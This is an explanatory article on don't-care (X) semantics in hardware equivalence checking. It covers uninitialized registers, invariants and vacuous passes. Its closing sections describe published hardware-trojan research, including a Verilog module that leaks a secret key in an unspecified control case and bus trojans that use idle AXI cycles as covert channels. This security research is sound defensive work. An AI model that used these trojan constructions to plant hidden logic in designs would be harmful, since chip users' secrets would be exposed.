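So far, each output has had its own set of allowed values. That is not enough when two outputs depend on the same unspecified value:

```verilog
assign a = 1'bx;
assign b = ~a;
```

Output `a` equals the X, and `b` is its inverse. Each output can be 0 or 1, so a tool that checks each output separately assigns {0,1} to both. It then accepts an implementation in which `a` and `b` are both constant 1, even though `a` can be 1 only if the X is 1, and `b` can be 1 only if the X is 0.

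The loose version of the check requires that, for every input, some choice of the unspecified values gives the implementation's result on each output, and the choice may differ from one output to the next. The exact version requires a single choice for each input that gives the implementation's result on all outputs at once.

The difference matters if the rest of the chip relies on `a` and `b` being opposites. Suppose each signal switches on a circuit that drives a shared wire. The reference always switches on exactly one circuit, and the designer may not care which. The accepted implementation switches on both circuits, which can then drive the wire to opposite values.

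Turpin's circuit has the same problem. For the input 01, `o2` is always the inverse of `o1`, so the reference allows only the output pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0). A checker that compares each output separately would also accept (0, 0) and (1, 1), which none of the four possible netlists produces.

In *Be careful with don´t cares*, IBM researchers Brand, Bergamaschi and Stok (1995) start from the common expectation that any correct implementation can replace its specification inside a larger design without breaking that design. They call this property replaceability. It holds automatically without don't-cares, because the implementation and specification compute the same function. If the specification has don't-cares, replaceability depends on what "don't care" means, and Brand and colleagues derive the conditions for it under three different meanings.

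*Don't cares in synthesis* (1998), a later paper by the same authors, reports a stronger result. In the design languages of the time, a team that used X without restriction and implemented a large design one part at a time could not be sure that the final result was correct. In the two-line circuit, for example, one team might implement `a` and another `b`, each told that its output is X. Both teams can then choose 1, which makes the combined circuit wrong even though each part is correct on its own.

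The exact check needs a description of which output combinations are allowed for each input combination. In *External Don't Cares in Logic Synthesis*, Lee, Riener and De Micheli use a Boolean relation, which lists every allowed pairing of an input combination with an output combination. An implementation is compatible with the relation if every pairing of input and output combinations it produces is on the list.

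In one example, two outputs feed another stage of logic that responds the same way to 01 and 10. Synthesis may therefore replace 01 with 10, flipping both outputs. Don't-cares specified separately for each output cannot express this freedom, because they would also permit flipping only one.

Lee and colleagues also warn that using one don't-care can invalidate another. Suppose later logic reads only `p OR q`, and both signals are 1. Each signal is a don't-care as long as the other stays at 1, because changing it to 0 doesn't affect the OR. If synthesis sets both to 0, the OR changes to 0.

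An ordinary miter cannot check a Boolean relation, since there may be no single correct output to compare with. Lee and colleagues replace the miter with a specification circuit, which takes the inputs and the implementation's outputs and outputs 1 if the combination is acceptable. A SAT solver then searches for an input that makes this circuit output 0. For `a` and `b`, the circuit is a single XOR gate. It outputs 0 when both are 1, so the faulty implementation fails the check.

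Synthesis tools can use this freedom to make circuits smaller. Lee and colleagues took ten circuits that their strongest optimization could not shrink further and added randomly generated external don't-cares. The same method then removed between 0.5 and 31 percent of the gates.

### Why EQY accepts values that no choice of X produces

Exact checking takes more computation than a plain miter, because the solver must find an input for which the outputs differ under every choice of the reference's unspecified values. According to YosysHQ, this extra level of quantification would prevent EQY from treating the comparison as an ordinary safety property, which many fast solvers can handle.

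EQY uses a method that needs less computation. It evaluates the reference with three values (0, 1 and x), following the rules of simulation except that an `if` with an unknown condition gives x wherever its branches disagree. In the implementation, EQY replaces each x with a free bit. The miter then accepts any value from the implementation where the reference has x.

In the two-line example, these rules give both `a` and `b` the value x in the reference, so they accept an implementation in which both are 1. A tool can still catch the error if it splits the comparison at `a` and feeds the same `a` to both versions of `b`. The reference then requires `b` to be 0 when `a` is 1, so an implementation that fixes `b` at 1 fails the check.

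Three-valued calculation can also make the check accept an impossible value on a single output. Turpin's example of X-pessimism is `assign b = a & ~a;`. In hardware `b` is always 0, but the calculation gives x when `a` is x, so the miter accepts a netlist that outputs 1. X-pessimism in the reference of an equivalence check therefore causes false passes, rather than the false alarms it causes in simulation.

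To allow for this, YosysHQ advises users to verify any property they expect to carry over to the implementation using the three-valued reading of the reference. Under that reading, `b` may be x, so nobody could prove that it is always 0.

### Default settings after 2003

Conformal's default changed within a few years. In *E Gates*, a thread on Cadence's user forum, the user broesicke asked why points of type E had appeared in the RTL during a comparison with gates. A reply from December 2007 explained that E marks an X in the implementation, and that the RTL should have been loaded as the reference. It also listed the default setting's verdicts, which are those of a consistency check. An X in the reference matches anything, but a 0 or 1 there matches only itself.

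The reply also described a stricter setting that amounts to an equality check. It recommended this setting for some comparisons between two RTL designs but advised against it for comparing RTL with gates, where Turpin had found it useful. It warned that any other combination of settings could make the tool "too loose very easily".

sujittikekar1, in *help needed*, a later thread, asked which of two RTL versions should be the reference. The same respondent chose the older one and added that the default would not report don't-cares that the new RTL had changed, which was "OK for most people". By the rules in the earlier reply, this is only half true. The default accepts a new version that replaces an X with a fixed value, but it reports one that replaces a fixed value with an X.

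Later releases of Formality still check consistency by default and offer equality as an option. The open-source tool EQY also checks in one direction. According to YosysHQ's *EQY Strategies*, the strategy it recommends as a good first choice treats the reference as three-valued by default. Turning off three-valued treatment can prevent EQY from proving equivalence for designs with don't-cares or uninitialized registers.

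Yosys, the synthesis program on which EQY is built, has other equivalence commands with a different default. According to YosysHQ's *Equivalence checking*, they model undefined values only if users turn on the `-undef` option. With the option on, the rule is again one-way. YosysHQ's *equiv_induct*, a 2020 correction to one of these commands, defines two values as matching if the reference is undefined, or if both are defined and equal. Before the correction, the command also counted an undefined implementation value as a match when the meaningless bit stored for it happened to equal the reference.

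| Tool | Default treatment of X |
|---|---|
| Formality, 2003 and later releases | Consistency check |
| Conformal, 2003 | Two-sided don't-care check |
| Conformal, 2007 | Consistency check |
| EQY | Consistency check with a three-valued reference |
| Yosys equivalence commands | Undefined values not modelled unless the user adds `-undef` |

The documentation for `equiv_induct` also warns that the command uses a "weak definition of 'equivalence'". It proves that two circuits will keep agreeing once their outputs have matched for a set number of cycles (four by default), but simulation has to show that they match initially. A pass from this command can therefore be weaker evidence of equivalence than a pass from EQY, which comes from the same project. *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) uses the command to judge Verilog written by AI models, without stating how it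 treats X.

### Whether a consistency pass can be an error

The consistency check arguably made no mistake on Turpin's circuit. The designer declared that `o1` could take either value when `i1` is 0, the synthesis tool picked one, and the checker confirmed that the choice was allowed. Turpin agrees on this point, writing that the checker has "verified that the synthesis tool has correctly implemented the circuit".

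The objection is right about the checker, but it does not justify what engineers usually conclude from a pass. They compare the RTL with the netlist so that they can rely on tests they ran on the RTL. After a consistency pass, they can rely on the netlist to obey a rule they proved on the RTL for every choice of the Xs. But the pass does not guarantee that something possible in the RTL is still possible in the netlist, and Turpin's test checked whether `o2` can be 1. Using a formal tool instead of simulation would not have helped. It would have found that `o2` becomes 1 when the X is 0, but `o2` would still have been stuck at 0 in netlist B.

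By assigning X, the designer also implied that nothing depends on `o1` when `i1` is 0. That was false, but neither the synthesis tool nor the checker tested it. A consistency check assumes that the rest of the design ignores an unspecified value, so someone has to establish that separately.

The objection is weaker for the other rules. A two-sided check that accepts an X in place of a 0 allows something the reference forbids. So does a check that accepts `a` and `b` both at 1, if a single unknown value determines both in the reference. YosysHQ avoids that contradiction by defining the reference by its three-valued reading, in which the two outputs are x and x. This is coherent, but it puts a burden on the user. An engineer could prove with an ordinary formal tool, which tries 0 and 1 for the X, that `a` and `b` always differ in the RTL, and EQY's rules would still accept a netlist in which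 they are always equal.

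## Uninitialized registers, unreachable states and the assumptions given to a checker

An X in the source code leaves a value unspecified every time the design reaches that line, whereas a register without a reset is unspecified only at power-on. That initial value can still affect everything the circuit does afterwards. The starting values also determine which states are reachable. Equivalence checkers follow different conventions about a design's starting state, which can change the verdict.

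### Where the check starts

Leaving out reset lines saves space and reduces delay, according to *Sequential optimization in the absence of global reset* (Singhal, Pixley and colleagues, 2003). The paper also describes industrial designs with no obvious reset state. Some had several groups of registers on separate reset lines, some computed the reset signal with other logic, and some were already in use before the reset became active. A design with t registers and no reset can power up in any of 2^t states.

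The module below has one such register:

```verilog
module pass (clk, d, y);
  input clk, d;
  output y;
  reg inv;
  always @(posedge clk) inv <= inv;
  assign y = d ^ inv;
endmodule
```

Suppose the reference is a plain wire, `y = d`. Nothing changes `inv`, perhaps because an engineer removed the logic that used to write it. The module behaves like the wire if `inv` powers up at 0, but inverts every bit until the chip powers off if `inv` powers up at 1.

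| Starting rule | `inv` at the start | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Every register starts at 0 | 0 | Equivalent |
| Every register may start at 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | Different when `inv` is 1 |
| Start from the state that the reset sequence leaves behind | X, because reset does not touch `inv` | Different if the tool tries both values |
| First find inputs that force every register to a known value | No such inputs exist | No comparison, because the tool rejects the module |

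The zero rule appears in *Sequential equivalence of aignets*, a manual page for the theorem prover ACL2. It explains that equivalent circuits may encode their states differently, so a checker cannot require them to agree from every starting value. Requiring agreement from just one pair of starting states is too weak, because a circuit could then count as equivalent to two others that never agree with each other. The module above, for example, matches a wire when `inv` starts at 0 and an inverter when it starts at 1. The two-sided don't-care check has the same flaw, because X matches both 0 and 1.

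A design can fail a comparison with itself if every register may start with any value. Tech Design Forum's *Comparing your design to itself* explains that a formal tool may set an uninitialized register to 1 in one copy and 0 in the other. The mismatch is a real problem if the register's value affects an output, as it does in this example. But Baumgartner and colleagues found that random starting values often cause false mismatches unless engineers add constraints.

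IBM therefore took its starting state from the chip's own reset sequence. Its engineers set every register to X and simulated the sequence with X on all other inputs. Most registers then held 0 or 1. Any register still at X could take either value, so this method would expose `inv`. But before a project had working reset logic, the engineers used an approximate starting state, often with nearly every register at 0, which would hide the difference.

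Ghorab and colleagues assume that both designs start from comparable reset states, but the Yosys induction command they use does not itself prove that the outputs match initially. They also warn that their proofs, with a depth of 30 cycles, may miss bugs that appear only after a longer initialization.

A combinational check has no starting state and assumes that paired registers begin with equal values. *Seqver*, a paper by Kaiss, Goldenberg and colleagues on Intel's sequential checker, shows how this can cause a false pass. In its example, each design has a register whose clock is stuck at 0 and so never loads a value. The logic feeding the two registers differs, but the check passes because registers that are equal now will still be equal in the next cycle, even though nothing in the hardware makes them equal to begin with. The Intel checker first searches for inputs that take every register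 from X to a known value. It finds none for these designs and reports the problem before comparing them.

### Sequential hardware equivalence and safe replacement

Carl Pixley proposed sequential hardware equivalence, a definition of equivalence that needs no known starting state. In *Multi-level Synthesis for Safe Replaceability*, Pixley, Singhal and colleagues review this definition and argue for a stricter rule.

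Two states are equivalent if every input sequence produces the same outputs from both. A pair of states, one from each design, is alignable if some input sequence takes the two designs to equivalent states. The designs are equivalent if every such pair is alignable. If they are, a single input sequence takes them to equivalent states whatever their power-on states. This definition ignores the outputs the designs produce before they reach equivalent states.

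Pixley and colleagues object that the surrounding circuit may be unable to produce the aligning sequence, and that designers often don't know one. Another block may also depend on the outputs while the sequence is being applied, perhaps for its own initialization. Some useful designs have no aligning sequence, so under the definition they are not equivalent even to themselves. The module with `inv` also has none, because no input can bring its two possible states together.

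Safe replacement is a stricter condition. Let λ(s, π) be the sequence of outputs that a design produces from state s given the input sequence π. A new design D1 is a safe replacement for an old design D0 if, for every state s1 of D1 and every finite input sequence π, D0 has a state s0 such that λ1(s1, π) = λ0(s0, π). Any output sequence that the new design can produce after power-on is then one that the old design could have produced from the same inputs.

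A duplicated register shows the difference between the two definitions:

```verilog
// original
always @(posedge clk) r <= d;
assign a = r;
assign b = ~r;

// replacement
always @(posedge clk) begin
  r1 <= d;
  r2 <= d;
end
assign a = r1;
assign b = ~r2;
```

After one clock cycle, `r`, `r1` and `r2` all hold the same bit, and the designs agree from then on. Any single input therefore aligns every pair of states, so the designs are equivalent under Pixley's definition. But `r1` can power up at 1 and `r2` at 0, which makes `a` and `b` both 1 in the first cycle. In the original, `a` and `b` are opposites in every state, so the new design is not a safe replacement. In the earlier shared-wire example, both circuits could drive the wire at the same time in that first cycle.

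Pixley and colleagues give a larger example, a circuit that outputs 1 when its last two inputs were equal. Retiming, an optimization that moves registers across logic without changing the steady behavior, splits one register into two. If the copies power up with different values, the new circuit can output 0 after receiving two 1s, which the original never does.

Safe replacement allows the matching state s0 in the old design to depend on the input sequence. In one example, a state of the new design behaves like one old state if the first input is 0 and like another if it is 1. The surrounding circuit cannot detect this, because it receives the response to only one input sequence after each power-on.

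Safe replacement, like the consistency check, has a direction. The plain wire is a safe replacement for the module with `inv`, but not the reverse. The relation is transitive, and a replacement may lose behavior that the original could show from some power-on states. The relation also compares all outputs together, which avoids the error of approving `a` and `b` separately when one unknown determines both. Singhal and colleagues prove that safe replacement holds under composition, so replacing a block with a safe replacement makes the whole new design a safe replacement for the old one. Pixley's earlier definition does not guarantee this.

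The condition leaves little room for optimization. Singhal, Pixley and colleagues, in *Exploiting Power-up Delay for Sequential Optimization*, relax it by letting the new design run for n cycles on arbitrary inputs before the comparison begins. The duplicated register passes with n = 1. Such a delay seems reasonable for many chips, which often wait at least a few thousand cycles after power-on for voltages to settle. But delays can add up when one block is changed twice. A change that needs two cycles followed by one that needs three may need five. Changes to separate blocks need only the longer delay. The relaxed rule also assumes that nothing depends on the outputs during the delay, so even one cycle may be too many if `a` and `b` control a shared wire.

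### A controller with five unreachable codes

When a design has a reliable reset, many combinations of register values can never occur. A combinational check still includes them, which can cause false alarms like the one in Feng and colleagues' four-bit register.

A small controller illustrates the problem. It waits in an idle state until `go` is 1, then spends one cycle in a busy state and one in a done state before returning to idle. It uses one-hot encoding, which gives each state its own register and sets exactly one register to 1 at a time.

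```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset) begin
    idle <= 1'b1;  busy <= 1'b0;  done <= 1'b0;
  end else begin
    idle <= (idle & ~go) | done;
    busy <= idle & go;
    done <= busy;
  end

assign active = busy | done;   // version A
assign active = ~idle;         // version B
```

Three registers have eight possible codes, but the controller uses only three of them. In general, a one-hot design with n states leaves 2^n − n codes unused. The two versions of `active` agree on all three reachable codes.

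| `idle` `busy` `done` | Reachable after reset | Version A | Version B | Miter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 001 | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 000 | no | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The versions differ on four of the five unreachable codes, so the combinational check fails. It might return 000 as a counterexample, although the controller never enters that state after a reset.

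An engineer can remove the false alarm with an invariant, a condition that holds in every reachable state. Here the invariant is that exactly one of the three registers is 1. Seufert and Scholl (2026), in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling*, list three conditions that such an invariant must meet to prove equivalence:

1. It holds in every starting state.
2. If it holds in one cycle, it also holds in the next, whatever the inputs.
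3. Wherever it holds, the outputs of the two designs agree.

All three are easy to check for the controller. Reset sets the registers to 100, which has exactly one 1. From 100, the next code is 100 if `go` is 0 and 010 if `go` is 1. The code after 010 is 001, and the code after 001 is 100. A reset at any time returns the controller to 100, so the invariant always holds. Whenever it holds, `idle` is 0 exactly when `busy` or `done` is 1, so the check passes once the invariant is added.

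The proof depends on the reset. Without it, the controller could power up in any of the eight codes. If it powered up in 000, it would stay there, and version A would output 0 forever while version B would output 1 forever. Pixley and colleagues point out that optimizations that rely on unreachable states gain nothing when no register has a reset, since every state is then a possible starting state.

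### Invariants that are too weak or too strong

An invariant limits the states a checker examines. One that includes every reachable state and some unreachable ones is an over-approximation. A pass is then reliable because the check has covered every reachable state, but a failure may be a false alarm. A condition that excludes a reachable state isn't a true invariant, and the checker may pass two designs that differ in that state. A checker that examines only a subset of the reachable states is using an under-approximation. Any mismatch it finds is real, but a pass doesn't rule out mismatches in the reachable states the checker didn't examine.

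A third version of the controller illustrates both errors. Version C uses `assign active = busy`, so it wrongly outputs 0 in the done state.

| Condition given to the checker | Codes examined | A against B | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Fails (false alarm) | Fails (real bug) |
| At least one register is 1 | 7 | Fails (false alarm) | Fails (real bug) |
| Exactly one register is 1 | 3 | Passes | Fails (real bug) |
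| Exactly one register is 1, and `done` is 0 | 2 | Passes | Passes (wrongly) |

The condition "at least one register is 1" is true in every reachable state, and an engineer can prove it, but it still allows three codes on which A and B disagree. The last condition excludes 001, the done state, which the controller enters every time it completes a job. Trying to prove this condition would fail because the busy state leads directly to the done state. If an engineer assumes it without proof, the checker reports a pass and gives no warning.

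The risk grows with the number of conditions. According to Kaiss and colleagues, one block at Intel needed hundreds of extra properties for combinational checking, but only 50 after designers rewrote it in a more abstract form and checked it sequentially. Kaiss and colleagues recommend proving such properties to avoid leaving holes in the verification. For the same reason, Feng and colleagues used model checking at AMD to prove the constraints that designers had given to a combinational checker.

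An invariant may also hold in only one mode of operation. Baumgartner and colleagues describe chips with a scan chain, which connects most of the registers in series so that engineers can shift in any values. The one-hot condition need not hold during shifting. IBM's engineers usually disabled the scan logic during an equivalence check, so the check could not detect differences that appear only while that logic is active. They could also leave chosen mode bits unconstrained, so that one check covered every mode the product would support.

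### Assumptions about inputs

Engineers also restrict the inputs that a checker may try. IBM's checks excluded invalid instruction codes when a design had been optimized on the assumption that they would never arrive. The engineers could also ignore outputs in cycles where the values didn't matter. For example, a block whose clock stops during idle periods may produce different outputs in those periods from a version whose clock keeps running. Baumgartner and colleagues say that engineers should validate the input constraints independently.

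Errors in these assumptions have the same effects as errors in invariants. If an assumption admits inputs that never occur, it can cause false alarms, and if it excludes inputs that do occur, it can hide a bug. Suppose an engineer changes one line of the controller:

```verilog
done <= busy & ~go;
```

The new version behaves like the old one as long as `go` is 0 during the busy cycle, so the equivalence check passes under that assumption. But if the neighboring block holds `go` at 1 for two cycles, the controller moves from idle to busy and then to 000, where it stays until the next reset. The new version's one-hot invariant also holds only under the assumption about `go`. To justify the pass, someone has to prove that the neighboring block always keeps `go` at 0 during the busy cycle.

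An assumption can also be so strong that the design hardly does anything. If the checker assumes that `go` is always 0, the controller never leaves the idle state. Version C then passes the equivalence check against version A, because the checker never reaches the done state where they differ. The property "whenever `busy` is 1, `done` is 1 in the next cycle" also passes, but only because `busy` is never 1.

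Such a result is called a vacuous pass. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which is true of any system that never receives a request. It defines a pass as vacuous if some part of the property has no effect on whether the system satisfies it. To test a part, a tool replaces it with "true" and then with "false". If the verdict is the same both times, that part had no effect. For the controller, replacing "`done` is 1 in the next cycle" with "false" gives a property that requires `busy` never to be 1. This property still passes when `go` is always 0, so the original pass was vacuous.

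The extreme case is a set of assumptions that contradict each other. One engineer might assume that `go` is 1 in the first cycle after reset, and another that `go` is 0 whenever the controller is idle. The controller is idle in the first cycle after reset, so no input can satisfy both. The SAT solver therefore returns "unsatisfiable", the same result it gives when two designs are equivalent. Under these assumptions, any two designs would pass a comparison, and any property and its negation would both pass.

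Engineers can detect a contradiction in the assumptions by removing the miter condition and checking whether any input satisfies them. They can also add a property that is known to be false and confirm that it fails. Neither test would detect the assumption that `go` is always 0, because a run in which the controller stays idle still satisfies it. To detect that, they need to check whether the design can reach each state they care about under the assumptions, including busy and done.

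### How tools prove invariants

The three conditions for an invariant each involve only one clock cycle, so a SAT solver can check them much as it checks combinational equivalence. Finding an invariant strong enough to prove equivalence is harder.

An engineer might try to prove directly that versions A and B of the controller have the same output. They do in every reachable state, but one-step induction fails because it assumes only that the outputs agree in the current state. The outputs agree in the unreachable state 011, but the next state is 101, where they differ. Adding the one-hot condition excludes 011, so the proof succeeds.

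Another solution is k-induction, which assumes the outputs have agreed for k consecutive cycles and tries to prove they agree in the next one. The tool must also check the first k cycles from reset. For the controller, k = 2 is enough. The only code that leads to 011 is 110, where the versions disagree, so the controller cannot be in 011 in the second of two agreeing cycles.

Increasing k doesn't always help. Seufert and Scholl give an example of two equivalent circuits with a loop of two unreachable states. The outputs agree in both states, but one of the states also leads to a third in which the outputs differ. A solver can go around the loop any number of times before leaving it, so the proof fails for every k. A tool can avoid this by forbidding repeated states, but the search then takes more computation, and some tools leave the restriction out.

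Reachability analysis instead starts from reset and keeps adding the states the design can enter next until the set stops growing. For the controller, the set grows from {100} to {100, 010} and then to {100, 010, 001}, where it stops. The final set is the strongest possible invariant, but each extra register can double the number of states. Kaiss and colleagues note that the classical methods run into capacity limits for this reason.

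IC3, a widely used model-checking algorithm, keeps a series of sets F0, F1, F2 and so on instead of computing the exact set of reachable states. F0 contains the starting states, and each later set Fi contains every state reachable within i cycles, and usually others too. If the last set contains a state in which the outputs differ, IC3 uses a SAT solver to check whether any state in the previous set leads to it. If none does, IC3 removes the bad state, often along with many similar ones. If one does, IC3 repeats the check for that earlier state, one set further back. A chain that reaches a starting state is a real counterexample. If two neighboring sets become equal, that set is an invariant that meets all three conditions.

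Baumgartner and colleagues report that techniques for demonstrating alignment from every power-on state worked on designs with hundreds of registers, or in some cases a few thousand, while IBM's tool handled tens of thousands from known states. This difference in capacity was one of IBM's main reasons for requiring a starting state.

### Certified sequential checks

A sequential checker is a large program that combines many algorithms, and a bug in any of them could cause a false pass. Many checkers simplify the designs before comparing them, often with the same kinds of transformation they are supposed to verify. Seufert and Scholl built a checker that also produces a certificate, a file that lets a separate program confirm the result.

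The tool simulates the two designs to guess which signals always agree, and IC3 uses these guesses as temporary assumptions. The tool discards any guess that it refutes or finds too hard to prove, and it must prove every guess it still relies on before reporting equivalence. A wrong guess can therefore slow the check but cannot cause a false pass, whereas an engineer's unproved assumption can. If the tool has moved registers to simplify the problem, it translates the final invariant back to the original designs.

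The certificate is this final invariant. An independent program called Certifaiger checks the three conditions without repeating the search. All but three of the certificates took less than 10 seconds to check, and the slowest took about seven and a half minutes.

In the experiments, the tool proved equivalence for all 21 benchmark circuits that had undergone retiming alone. Seufert and Scholl compared it with rIC3, a general model checker that also produces certificates and has won two recent competitions. On the circuit b22, the new tool used about 6 seconds of processor time, compared with 39,234 for rIC3. The new tool also solved all 310 problems in a separate comparison set within 20 seconds each, while rIC3 solved 302 with a limit of ten minutes.

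Results were less complete when synthesis had also rewritten the logic between the registers, because some of these comparisons exceeded the limits of one hour and 4 gigabytes of memory. One was the circuit pci_bridge32, which ABC's uncertified checker also failed to solve. ABC and the new tool each solved some circuits that the other could not.

A certificate removes the need to trust the program that found the proof, but it doesn't show that the hardware starts in the state the proof assumes. Seufert and Scholl's method gives every register a fixed initial value. If someone compares the module containing `inv` with a plain wire and starts `inv` at 0, the condition "`inv` is 0" meets all three requirements, and an independent checker would correctly accept it. A chip whose `inv` powers up at 1 would still invert every bit.

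## Malicious logic in behavior that no specification constrains

A consistency check accepted the stuck output in Turpin's circuit because the reference allowed it. That bug was accidental, but an attacker can deliberately add logic whose behavior the reference also allows, and the check will accept that too.

### Trojans that break the specification and trojans that don't

Most stealthy trojans stay inactive until a rare trigger occurs (*An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, 2026). For example, the public benchmark AES-T1000 is an encryption circuit that leaks its key when it receives one particular 128-bit message. According to *Design for Assurance* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the trigger has a probability of 1 in 2^128, so random simulation has no realistic chance of finding it, but an equivalence check against a clean reference can.

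Fern, working with Kwang-Ting Cheng and others, studied trojans that change a signal only when the specification leaves its value open. The reference allows every value such a trojan produces, so the trojan can be active in most cycles instead of staying dormant. Neither testing every possible input sequence nor running a perfect sequential equivalence checker would expose it.

Malicious logic that affects only unspecified behavior also defeats many tools that look for trojans by searching for logic that rarely switches. Hu, Li and colleagues exclude always-active trojans from their study because they expect routine testing to expose them. That is reasonable for a trojan that corrupts a specified output, but routine tests don't check unspecified outputs.

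A state machine's specification may not define the next state for every combination of state and input. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (2021) deals with trojans triggered by these undefined transitions.

### The argument that a leaking design can conform

Fern's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The reference leaves a value open in some situation.
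2. That situation occurs in normal use.
3. An observer can read the value, or something that depends on it.
4. A design can therefore leak a secret in that situation and still conform to the reference.

Fern illustrates it with a small module that transforms four bits of data in one of three ways:

```verilog
always @(*)
  case (control)
    2'b00:   tmp = data;
    2'b01:   tmp = data ^ key;
    2'b10:   tmp = ~data;
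    default: tmp = 4'bxxxx;
  endcase
```

A register copies `tmp` to the output `out` in each clock cycle. The designer does not need the setting 11 and leaves its result unspecified. In the leaking version, the module outputs the secret `key` for that setting. The table shows what happens when `data` is 0110 and `key` is 1011.

| `control` | Reference | An honest netlist | Leaking version |
|---|---|---|---|
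| 00 | 0110 | 0110 | 0110 |
| 01 | 1101 | 1101 | 1101 |
| 10 | 1001 | 1001 | 1001 |
| 11 | any value | 1001 | 1011 |

The clean netlist treats 11 like 10, so it doesn't need the second control bit. Both the clean and the leaking versions conform to the specification. Fern used Cadence Conformal to compare the clean RTL with leaking RTL and with a leaking netlist, and the tool flagged neither.

When `control` is 11, the reference allows the module to output any of 16 values for each of the 256 combinations of `data` and `key`. That gives 2^1024 acceptable functions of `data` and `key`, of which only 2^64 ignore the key. Even an uncompromised synthesis tool could pick a function that depends on the key, by treating 11 like 01. The checker cannot distinguish an accidental choice from a malicious one.

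Fern calls the module contrived, and it has a weakness as an example because anyone who knows `data` can already recover `key` at setting 01 by XORing `data` with the output. The trojan therefore helps only an observer who sees `out` but doesn't know `data`.

The first premise holds for almost any large design. Conference slides by Fern (2017) list common cases, including the signals in a floating-point unit while the processor executes a branch instruction, unused register fields, and unmapped memory addresses.

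The second premise is true of only some don't-cares. Nothing inside the toy module prevents `control` from being 11, although the surrounding circuit might. But a designer could safely assign X for the five unused codes of the one-hot controller. The controller never enters those states after a reset, so nothing could leak there in normal operation.

The third premise depends on whether an attacker can see a value that engineers ignore. Fern points out that engineers seldom count an unknown output in the middle of a long calculation as a bug if the final result is correct, but someone watching the chip's pins can still read the intermediate values. In a published elliptic-curve processor, Fern found don't-cares of this sort that would let a trojan leak the whole secret key. If an unspecified value goes only to a block that discards it, an attacker would have to alter that block too in order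 to leak anything.

The first premise alone is enough to make a design conform, since a design may do anything where the reference specifies no behavior. The second and third determine whether a conforming design can do harm, and a consistency check tests neither.

### A queue between reads

In the toy module, the open value is an X in trusted code. A value that the code fully determines can also be open if no rule or test mentions it.

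*Evaluating Assertion Set Completeness to Expose Hardware Trojans and Verification Blindspots* (Fern and Cheng, 2019) describes a queue that holds up to 16 entries of 8 bits. A read occurs only when two control signals are both 1. Between reads, the clean queue keeps its last output. The altered queue passes incoming data directly to the output when a particular one of the two signals is 1 and the other is 0. If the queue carries sensitive data, a component with access to the output may then receive data it otherwise would not.

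Fern and Cheng wrote assertions for the queue's "empty" and "full" signals and for its data output. The data assertion compares the output with the expected value only during a valid read. The trojan is inactive then, so the queue still returns the right data and satisfies the assertion.

An equivalence check against a clean copy of the RTL would catch this trojan, because that code defines exactly what the output does between reads. Fern and Cheng assume that the engineers have no clean copy and that the trojan is already in the RTL, so a comparison of that RTL with its netlist would pass. An equivalence check can therefore find the trojan easily if the attacker inserts it after the reference is chosen, but cannot find it if the reference already contains it.

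The study also found an unintentional bug in the queue, which came from publicly available code. When the queue was empty and received a read and a write in the same cycle, it output random data instead of passing the new data straight through. Neither the design nor the test plan covered that case. This is a small piece of evidence that such gaps arise without an attacker.

Fern found a similar gap in a serial port controller. Its mature commercial test suite had 80 tests and a checker for the rules of the bus connecting the controller to the processor. Fern altered the controller to put a chosen 32-bit value on its data output during every write. The processor reads that output only during read operations, which still returned correct data. The bus checker had no rule for the output during writes, so it caught the trojan only after Fern added one.

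### The bus study

A bus carries data between the processors, memories and other components of a chip. Its protocol defines signals that mark when a transfer is valid. Between transfers, the data lines can usually hold any value. In *Hiding Hardware Trojan Communication Channels in Partially Specified SoC Bus Functionality*, Fern, San and colleagues (2016) examined whether altered components could use these idle periods to pass data to each other. They worked mainly with AXI4, a widely used protocol from the chip designer ARM.

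The first test system connected three simulated processors to two small adder circuits. The trojan gave each adder a copy of the data that the other returned, which neither had access to in the clean design. More than 50 assertions supplied by ARM checked throughout the simulation whether the bus obeyed the protocol, and none failed. The trojan increased the number of registers and lookup tables (small programmable logic units) by at most 3 percent. In a larger system with four processors and six other components, the increase was at most 1.7 percent, because the trojan stayed the same size while the bus grew.

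The second test used a real programmable chip running Linux, with an administrator account and an ordinary user account. The administrator copied four bytes between two memory locations that the ordinary user had no permission to read. The ordinary user then found the same four bytes in a different memory that was open to everyone.

| Programmable part of the chip | Clean | Altered | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
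| Registers | 4,766 | 4,809 | 0.9% |
| Lookup tables | 4,149 | 4,201 | 1.2% |
| Clock frequency | 50 MHz | 50 MHz | none |

Fern and colleagues conclude that the trojan's size would be unlikely to reveal it. They also point out that bus access controls wouldn't stop it, because those controls inspect valid transfers, and the trojan neither changes nor creates any.

The attack in the study requires one altered component to send or copy the data and another to use it. The attacker in the Linux demonstration also needed an account on the machine and a program that let every user read part of the shared memory. The third premise can therefore be much harder to satisfy in a real system than in the toy module.

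Fern and Cheng later tried a different trojan on a similar system. The trojan let two processors covertly exchange data through an adder, using register bits that the adder did not need. This time the system ran 48 of ARM's assertions, and all held for both the clean and the altered design.

ARM's assertions exist to check that valid transfers follow the protocol, and the transfers did follow it, so these results should not count against the assertions. However, a report with no violations is not evidence that the bus carries only valid transfers.

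### Would a complete specification be enough?

Every trojan so far in this section relies on unspecified behavior, so an obvious defense is to specify all behavior. This is easy for the toy module. If the designer replaces `4'bxxxx` with `4'b0000`, the leaking version no longer conforms, and an equivalence check will report the mismatch.

A guarantee is much harder to give for a bus. Fern and colleagues say it would require engineers to define every bus signal in every situation, redesign the bus to match, and prove that it does. Hallman, Landoll and colleagues write in *An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness Assessment for Hardware Assurance* that a trusted and complete model of a block bought from an outside supplier could be used to prove that the block contains no functional trojan. They note that such models generally exist only for certain critical blocks.

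Even a complete specification leaves a second route open, because a circuit can contain don't-cares that nobody wrote.

### Internal don't-cares

The following circuit outputs `b` when `a` is 1 and `c` when `a` is 0:

```verilog
assign n1 = a & b;
assign n2 = ~a & c;
assign y  = n1 | n2;
```

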